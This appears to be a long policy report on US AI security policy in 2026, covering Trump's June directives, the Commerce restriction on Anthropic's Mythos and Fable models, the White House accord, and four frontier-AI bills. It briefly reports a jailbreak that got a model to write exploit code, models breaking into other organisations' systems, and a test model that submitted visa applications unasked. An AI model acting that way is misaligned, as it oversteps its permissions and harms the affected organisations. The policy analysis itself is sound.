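If Congress does not pass these bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. The December 2025 mandates would stay in force. The Defense Department's report on adversaries' AI is due on 31 January, so it will go to the new Congress.

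## The view that the White House should lead through speed and voluntary cooperation

While Congress was still negotiating its 2027 bills, the Trump administration was making AI security policy without new laws. Between June and December 2026, it issued two directives, signed a pledge with six companies and set up a task force. It also used a binding order to keep one company's best models off the market for two and a half weeks. Otherwise, the administration has relied on companies agreeing to its requests.

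Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August 2026 and leads the new task force, argues for speed. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal (Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*). In a CNBC interview on 30 September, he called the technology a national security issue and rejected a pause in developing stronger models, arguing that other countries would carry on while the United States backed away (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

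Supporters also think developers know their own models better than any agency could. CAISI, with its $10 million budget, depends on their help whatever the law requires, and some have given it generously. Under the testing agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026, developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This lets testers measure what a model can do as well as how reliably it refuses requests.

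Supporters of this view also worry that rules written into law become outdated too quickly. The 2019 order on deepfakes, which covered a single technique, is a fair example. A president can quickly rewrite a directive, and companies can quickly change a shared standard.

Being first would help with some dangers more than others. A country whose laboratories reach a new ability first is less likely to be surprised when a rival gets there, and its defenders can use the best models to find flaws before attackers do. But a lead doesn't stop a foreign hacker who has an account with an American company, and it makes American models more worth stealing. The lead may also be short. If open Chinese models are three to seven months behind, the United States has that long to use its advantage, so the case for speed depends heavily on what the government does in that time.

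### What Biden ordered in 2024, and what is left of it

Voluntary testing began before Trump's second term. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, made the AI Safety Institute, the office since renamed CAISI, the government's main contact with AI developers. He signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024, three months before he left office, and set deadlines for several kinds of test:

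- The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. It was to look for help with hacking and with biological or chemical weapons, for malicious behaviour without human direction, and for the ability to build other models that could do these things.
- The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop fast classified tests of how far a model could speed up attacks on computers.
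- The Energy Department had 120 days to seek the same ability for nuclear and radiological risks. Within 180 days it had to complete first evaluations, each no more than 30 days after its staff received the model.
- Energy, Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats.

Agencies had to send their results to the institute within 30 days, and the institute had to report to the president every year on the findings and whether any fixes worked. If a model looked dangerous, the institute would tell its developer.

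Biden dealt with foreign spying in a separate part. The White House and the DNI had 90 days to review whether the country's intelligence priorities gave enough weight to foreign threats against American AI companies and chipmakers. The DNI then had to list the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise them. The committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would let foreigners see how American companies train their models. A classified annex covered adversaries' own use of AI.

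All the testing of private models was voluntary, and Biden's compulsory reporting rules came from his executive order of the year before. The two administrations therefore differ less on testing than their language suggests. The larger difference is that Biden specified who would test for what and set a deadline for each part.

Trump left the memorandum in force for more than 16 months after he revoked the executive order, then rescinded it and its associated guidance in June 2026. By then every deadline in its sections on testing and foreign threats had passed, including the longest, 540 days for guidance on computer-based biological research. The rescission therefore mostly ended continuing work, such as the yearly reports to the president and the DNI's efforts to reduce the supply-chain risks on its list.

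The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, between the two memoranda. The plan recommended that CAISI lead the testing of frontier models for national security risks, working with developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and hacking. CAISI would also examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence. The intelligence agencies would work with CAISI, the Energy Department and White House staff to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. Biden's unclassified text had concentrated on what foreign spies might take from the United States, whereas this recommendation was about what foreign laboratories might build. These were all recommendations, and the plan set no deadlines for carrying them out.

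### The two directives of June 2026

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 shows how much he values speed. He had postponed the signing less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday. The period of access requested from developers before a model's release fell from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30 in the final version (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)).

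The cut from 90 days to 30 makes some sense given the lead over China. A 90-day review would use up nearly all of a three-month lead, though less than half of a seven-month one. But the company can continue its research while testers examine the finished model before release, so a longer review would mainly delay sales and customers' access, including access for those who defend networks. Testers with 30 days also have less time to discover what a skilled foreign team might find in a year.

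Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. Most of it concerns getting AI to American soldiers and intelligence officers. It gave agencies until early October to speed up purchases of models from several suppliers, and White House staff until early September to plan the computing power the agencies would need. Eight companies had already agreed in May to put their AI on the Defense Department's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

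The parts on foreign threats are shorter. Trump told the DNI to prioritize foreign AI and the Secretary of State to write a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. The published text sets no deadline for either task. Congress left the same gap in section 6601, and it affects the work most likely to prevent a surprise.

Other tasks do have one, and 3 October 2026 was the last day for each of these:

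- The Defense and Energy Departments, the DNI and the NSA had to form their partnerships with willing companies. Trump named distillation as one of the threats, which section 6601 leaves the NSA to decide. The help could include research that companies cannot do alone, better protection for data centres, and technical support like that which defence contractors receive.
- The DNI, the Defense Department and the NSA had to write a joint strategy with baseline security practices for AI across the national security agencies.
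- The NSA and the DNI had to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work.
- The government's personnel office had to begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies could call on.

The memorandum has no equivalent of the institute's yearly report and does not divide testing among agencies as Biden did. Part of that division remains in CAISI's agreements with developers and in the NSA's classified process under the June order.

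Trump was stricter with companies that sell AI to the government. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with any company that repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year for listed reasons, including sharing threat intelligence. The drafters seem to have recognized that an agency that drops a developer may also lose the developer's knowledge of foreign attackers. They also wanted contracts to ensure that no company or adversary could switch off or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on.

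Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described the memorandum as an effort to speed up the government's use of AI and to protect it against foreign theft and manipulation. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read both June directives as a turn toward caution after a period in which AI companies were relatively unrestricted. That seems right about the order of 2 June, which created a way for the government to examine models before release. That caution is harder to see in the memorandum, where it mostly means making sure the government's own AI works and stays available.

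### The restriction on Mythos and Fable

The first serious test came within days. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer networks.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received a government letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed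 the letter came from the Commerce Department.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when the company tested them. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit.

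Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, the order did little to reduce the danger that prompted it, because a foreign hacker could have got the same help elsewhere. The administration may have feared that someone would next find a wider jailbreak that exposed the hacking ability of the unprotected model. That fear would be reasonable, since Anthropic itself expects someone to find such a method eventually. But Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern.

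#### What happened at the NSA

Reports that the order cut off the NSA are partly true. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relied on two unnamed people. One knew of analysts who had been told they would lose Mythos, and the other thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams, who had been using Mythos to test the agency's own networks by attacking them, had lost it because their permission came through Project Glasswing.

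Parts of the agency lost access, which seems to have been a side effect. The Commerce Department was targeting foreigners, but Anthropic could comply only by shutting off everyone, including some of the government's own testers. One week earlier, Trump had signed a memorandum meant to guarantee that national security staff would have their AI tools when they needed them.

#### How the restriction ended

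On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos again (Wingrove and Metz (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). They included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which he wrote that exports of Mythos and Fable no longer needed a licence.

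Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic reports, agreed that they were extremely strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, computing power for research, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

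Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. This scale might have prevented much of the June dispute, because by Anthropic's evidence the Amazon method would have scored very low on added ability.

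Supporters of executive action can point to the episode's speed and results. The department acted three days after the models' release, and the talks produced a better filter and wider access for government testers in less time than Congress usually takes to act. But the government obtained these results through compulsion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. The company was also preparing to go public, and a public dispute with a government that could shut down its products would have worried investors.

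On the day of the partial clearance, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the administration's request. Wingrove and Metz describe this as a response to pressure. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but the request carried more weight because the government had forced a rival's model offline two weeks earlier.

#### Whether the order was lawful

The legal authority behind the order may be weaker than it looked. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two legal grounds. One lets the Commerce Department put temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

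The law firm found that the order was new in two ways. The department treated the model itself as a controlled technology, whereas its earlier rule had covered only model weights. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet did not count as exporting it. Members of Congress had a bill pending to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power. The second legal ground concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

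An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Because the department then withdrew the controls, a court may never decide whether it had the authority to impose them. The administration can therefore still threaten to impose controls again, and developers cannot know what would trigger them. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

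The administration tried to reduce the confusion on 4 August by meeting the large developers at the White House to discuss voluntary testing. It kept the resulting framework private, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy. These labs can hardly follow rules they have not seen, and foreign hackers have no reason to prefer a large company's model to a small one's.

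### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September the politics had changed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems, and midterm elections were five weeks away. On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI.

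Each company committed to four layers of control, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes almost in full. The company would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical threats, and make sure the models did not break into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, and an outside auditor would check them again. A committee of independent board members would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improved.

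The accord mainly responds to models that misbehave by themselves. Its first layer also addresses some foreign misuse, since a company that monitors for dangerous hacking requests will catch some foreign hackers. None of the four layers covers the theft of weights, distillation or finding out who a suspicious customer works for. A company could therefore pass an audit of every control while a foreign intelligence service was copying its model.

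The accord's coverage is also uneven. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and executives from Palantir and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, though Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out that some signatories were already taking several of the promised steps or had promised them before. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

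Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI, with Clayton as chairman. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump wanted the force to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

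The group held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The group must assess AI's risks and opportunities, examine existing laws and recommend responses to threats, including cyberattacks that use AI. The charter calls for dealing with threats without regulation that would stifle innovation and competition, according to Asianet Newsable, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

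Members also agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a separate report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and on control of models. The report could discuss foreign attackers under the first two topics, but the meeting's published agenda has no item on foreign AI projects. Memorandum 11 assigns that subject to Clayton's own agencies, so he could include their findings in the February report.

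The most useful assignment for countering foreign misuse went to Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense and one of the group's vice chairs. He is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Congress considered a similar idea in 2024 in section 504, which failed. If Michael's system works and a foreign intelligence service tries to steal one company's model, the other companies could receive a warning within hours.

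Stan also reports that the group's leaders told the companies they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or attempts to dodge responsibility. But the meeting did not cover new laws or rules, so it is unclear what the leaders would do to a company that reported late. The first case before them involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

The clear advantage of Clayton's appointment is that the DNI, who can see what the intelligence agencies know about foreign AI, now also leads the main discussions with the companies that foreign services are trying to exploit. But he has no police or regulatory power over those companies.

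The Justice Department announced its own task force in November 2026. Unlike Clayton's group, federal prosecutors can bring charges. However, they can do more about a thief on a company's American staff than about the foreign officer who recruited him.

### The first deadlines, and talks with China

For two months the accord had no timetable. On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX attending as the owner of xAI. According to the White House statement that CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports, the companies agreed to several dates:

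- By 31 December 2026, each will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls.
- By the same day, each "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can see in January whether a company has named an auditor. Judging whether the audit is good will take longer, because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the audits. The companies also choose and pay the auditors themselves, and the published dates include no deadline for sending the results to the government.

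At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". News emerged the same week that the NSA had asked two of the companies to pause such research.

Talks with China matter to this view because it depends largely on the assumption that a rival would not slow down. Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping have discussed AI and agreed that safeguards are necessary, according to a headline on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The agreement doesn't commit either government to a particular safeguard, and neither could easily confirm that the other had one.

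American diplomacy has otherwise been modest. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that the divide between the two countries widened over the summer of 2026. The United States sent a working-level representative, a senior adviser from the White House science office, to one large international meeting on AI governance. An administration that expects to stay ahead has less reason to bargain, but if its lead is only a few months, it may want limits on Chinese models fairly soon.

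### The objection that no one can enforce the accord

Critics mainly complain that a company can break its promises without penalty. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* points out that the accord sets out no consequences for ignoring it. When a reporter asked Trump whether the accord was binding in any way, he answered, "I think it's morally binding." Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" (Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*). Representative Ro Khanna, also a Democrat, welcomed the outside auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of to the companies' leaders.

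The administration replies that the law already punishes carelessness. Trump's adviser David Sacks has argued that existing security laws would apply to companies that neglect these problems. Clayton has pointed to consumer protection and product liability law, and to the Justice Department. Safety advocates answer that such laws apply only after harm has occurred.

Liability is also harder to establish in cases of foreign misuse. If a foreign intelligence service used an American model to shut down a hospital, the hospital would probably have to show which model the attackers used, that the developer should have stopped them, and that they could not have done as much damage with another tool. Evidence of which model they used might be classified. If a foreign state steals a model, the harm may appear years later and fall on people who never dealt with the developer. Liability gives companies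 some reason to be careful, but it is a poor substitute for a duty to guard model weights.

Clayton has also compared AI with aviation, where the country "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time", and with his work at the Securities and Exchange Commission, where he sought to help companies raise money while protecting investors. Both examples illustrate growth under supervision better than they illustrate voluntary cooperation. Federal law has required licensed pilots and certified aircraft since 1926, and the commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions under Clayton, according to his official biography, as cited by Financial Express.

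A better reply is that the accord may be a first step. Its signatories accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and companies that have been audited for a year could tell Congress which requirements work. This would address the fear that legislators will write rules for last year's technology. But someone would have to collect the results, and the trial period would need an end date. Clayton's report in February is the obvious place for both. Anthropic has already asked for more than the accord provides. When it announced Fable's return in June, it wrote that rules for government involvement in AI releases should become "strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers.

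## The view that developers of the most powerful models need binding duties

The June order and the September accord let an agency inspect an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and a developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. An agency that can't inspect a model will struggle to predict how a foreign intelligence service might use it. Supporters of binding duties therefore want a law that makes developers of the strongest models submit to testing or audits, guard the weights and report serious incidents.

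Supporters of binding duties also doubt that a company will hold back while its rivals press on, and several industry leaders seem to share the worry. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If each would slow down only when the others did, a rule for everyone would solve their problem. Companies do sometimes hold back voluntarily, as OpenAI did that month with its Astra 6.1 model, but OpenAI wrote the safety standard and judged whether the model met it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reported that the model had failed the company's internal safety tests.

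Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, has pressed hardest for binding duties on national security grounds. He called the June order the administration's attempt "to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year" (*Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2026). Two days after the companies signed the accord, he vowed to keep pushing an AI safety bill that a Republican objection had blocked (Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senator Bernie Sanders goes further and wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. He called it "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts think nobody can control (Associated Press (2026), *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*).

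Sanders and many of the other sponsors are mainly worried about AI that escapes human control. Their bills are also relevant to foreign misuse, because a test of a model's ability to break into a power company's network is useful whether the model acts on its own or for a foreign attacker.

### Four bills and what they would require

U.S. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) in December 2024. All but Hassan had published a framework for such a law that April. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938).

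Two more bills followed in July 2026. Warner wrote the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5061. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925.

| | Romney and colleagues | Hawley and Blumenthal | Warner | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ training operations, general-purpose or built for a dangerous field, and available to US users | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Any model with, or adaptable to have, seriously dangerous abilities | Over 10²⁶ training operations, with more duties for bigger companies |
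| Tester | The developer, using a government test that the Commerce Department reviews | Energy Department | NSA | The developer and private auditors |
| Dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Use as a weapon by adversaries, loss of control, threats to infrastructure, harm to civil liberties and jobs | Serious risks to national or economic security, or to public health or safety | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
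| If a model does badly | Commerce may ban its release | The developer receives a report | The developer receives advice | Commerce may suspend it if catastrophe is imminent |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a banned model | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day | Up to $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

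Three of the bills cover models based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Companies can count these easily, but as training methods improve, developers can produce a model with the same hacking ability using fewer operations, so the threshold should probably fall over time. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the act would only let the official in charge raise the threshold. Warner's definition would cover a small model built for hacking, but a developer might not know whether the law applied until a new board at NIST had worked out the tests.

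Romney and his colleagues came closest to requiring a licence. Under their proposal, a new Commerce Department office would design a test of how much a model adds to what a person could do without such a model. The developer would run the test and send in the results, and the office could then open a review lasting up to 90 days. If the office banned the release, the developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, each with a limit of 90 days.

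Their bill also deals with theft. CISA, working with the NSA and others, would set security standards for model weights, and developers would have to follow them. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to collect foreign customers' names, locations and owners.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would compel developers to take part in testing and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The Energy Department would run classified tests in which the attackers are as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors". A company that refused could not release its model, but the bill has no clause to stop a company that took part from releasing its model immediately, even if the results were terrible.

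The two senators wanted evidence for a permanent system. The department would have 360 days to recommend one to Congress, including any licensing rules. It would also have to develop options for superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". This last requirement is close to the question that Congress dropped from the AI security playbook.

Under Warner's bill, a developer would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center its model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Companies that run critical infrastructure could use the NSA's test-bed to see what the model did to their systems. The NSA would then advise the developer on threats, including foreign use of the model for hacking, weapons and surveillance. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* that the developer would need no approval and would not have to fix anything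 the testers found.

The enforcement is rather weak. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, but a company can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The minimum fine of $100,000 is also small. It would be roughly 2 percent of the daily revenue of a company that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's highest tier, which would take in about $4.6 million a day.

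#### Audits and emergency orders

Obernolte and Trahan leave the testing to developers and auditors. Every developer above the computing threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor each year to check that they followed it. Companies above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether the plan was good enough and report at least every six months.

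The incident rule would be especially useful against theft, since unauthorised access to model weights counts as a critical incident. Distillation probably doesn't count, because it doesn't require access to the weights. A foreign hacker's ordinary use of an American model doesn't count either, unless it results in a catastrophe.

An outside organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full one. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

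The sponsors also meant to restrain the government by barring federal officials from restricting a model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. This limit might have prevented the Commerce Department from using export controls against Mythos and Fable in June, or at least made it give another reason.

On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for ignoring an emergency order, according to Asianet Newsable. Such an order would work on a model that the company runs itself, but not on a stolen copy running on a foreign state's computers.

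### Whether a stronger CAISI would bind anyone

Three months earlier, Lieu and Obernolte had introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), H.R. 8516, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would establish CAISI in law and require the director of NIST to set up the center if Congress funded it. The director or a chosen deputy would run the center, so it could not again go without a head, as it did in 2026.

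Testing would remain voluntary for developers. The center's activities "may include" evaluations, and its standards would also be voluntary. Other parts of the bill would bind companies, notably a ban on retaliating against AI whistleblowers, who could expose an ignored security problem.

The FRONTIER Act came from a June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan that was more generous to CAISI. The draft would have given the center legal standing and $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is about ten times CAISI's present budget. The draft also put the center in charge of overseeing binding duties, a job the FRONTIER Act gives to a new under secretary.

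Neither money nor legal standing would get CAISI into a laboratory that kept its doors shut.

### One dangerous model under the voluntary system and three bills

Suppose a very large American company trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the company's tests, the model finds previously unknown flaws in common network equipment and writes working attacks, something few hackers could do before. A foreign intelligence service plans to open an account under a false name as soon as the model goes on sale.

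Under the voluntary system, the NSA's director could designate the model and request up to 30 days to test it. The company could decline, or it could agree and then release the model despite the testers' alarm. The model would be released unless the company held it back or the White House applied pressure, as it did with GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department could also try export controls again, though its legal authority to do so is uncertain.

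Under the Romney bill, the company would have to run the official test and report the results, and Commerce could ban the release if the safeguards were too weak. The company might then train a better filter and ask for a second review, and the two reviews together could take six months. The bill doesn't expressly require a company to delay release during the first review, though Commerce could settle that by regulation.

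The test compares what people can do with the model to what they can do without any model of this class. Commerce could therefore ban the model for giving help that a rival's model already gives. Anthropic made this complaint about the June order, and it would be fair here if the rival's model were Chinese and free to download.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the same model would probably go on sale. The company would publish its risk assessment, and the outside organisation could criticise the safeguards, but Commerce could step in only if a catastrophe were imminent. A model that helps a foreign intelligence service read diplomats' email is dangerous, but the harm would fall far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If the outside organisation concluded that the model could soon help someone black out a region, Commerce could suspend it within days and stop the company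 from using it internally. The Romney bill would not restrict internal use, because its ban covers only release outside the company.

Warner's bill would delay the model by three weeks, which defenders could use to fix the flaws the model had found. None of the three bills would make the company check who was behind the new account. The Romney bill would require such checks only from chip sellers and cloud companies.

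### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Cost is a fair objection to some of these bills. Hawley and Blumenthal provide no new money for a testing programme that would need rare and expensive staff, whereas Romney and his colleagues authorised $50 million in their bill. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on an industrial security blog, also objects that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is already regulation in practice and would grow into more. Hawley and Blumenthal would probably accept this, since they wrote their bill to prepare for federal oversight.

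On the cost to companies, Obernolte responds that his bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office). A start-up would mostly have to publish reports and disclose incidents.

Leaks from government testers could do more damage. Warner's bill would bring the weights of every leading American model to one agency, and a foreign intelligence service that got in could steal them all. The sponsors mostly address this risk through provisions in their bills. Hawley and Blumenthal specify classified testing, Romney's proposed office would need procedures to protect companies' secrets, and Warner would limit what researchers using the test-bed could publish. The FRONTIER Act has the most practical safeguard, since a developer could make auditors work on its premises and restrict their notes. Warner's bill doesn't let developers require this of the NSA. I consider this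 the bill's most serious weakness, because its purpose is to protect American models from foreign spies.

Trump's main objection is that limits would help China. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," he said on the day of the accord, according to an Associated Press report carried by CityNews Toronto. Warner replies that the country can both lead in AI and have sensible rules, and that "our leadership depends on getting this right" (*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office). Warner's three weeks would use up little of the American lead, but two 90-day reviews under the Romney bill could use up most of it.

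Binding duties would also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. The Romney bill covers any large model available to American users, which would include a large Chinese model that anyone can download, but American courts could do little to a laboratory in Beijing that ignored the fine.

Large firms may also shape the rules to suit themselves. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026 (Khan (2026), *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has said that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). These two measures are the core of the FRONTIER Act, which would also exempt companies from several state laws.

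The bill's sponsors tried to keep the auditors honest. An auditor's pay could not depend on its findings, auditors and developers could not have a financial interest in each other, and Congress's own auditors would report each year on whether the licensed organisations were independent. But developers would still choose and pay their auditors, who might know little of what the NSA knows about foreign hackers.

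### Why none has passed, and what could change in January

The Romney bill had about two weeks before that Congress ended, and Romney was retiring. Obernolte and Trahan had more time, but their original draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Saxena reports that eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

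The dispute over state laws has been harder to settle. The FRONTIER Act would give companies one set of rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports by stopping states from adding their own. Its sponsors had laws in California, New York and Illinois in mind. Many safety groups want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, partly because they fear Congress will pass something weaker than those states already have.

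Opposition to binding duties only partly follows party lines. In September, the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), they were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model's release. Thune thought Congress could do this without harming the country's position in the AI race. But Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules, which gave other Republicans little reason to risk supporting them.

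Any of these bills still pending in January will lapse. In the new Congress, Democrats will have a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 seats in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. They will choose which bills get hearings and votes. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to replace Cruz as chair. She published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in the autumn.

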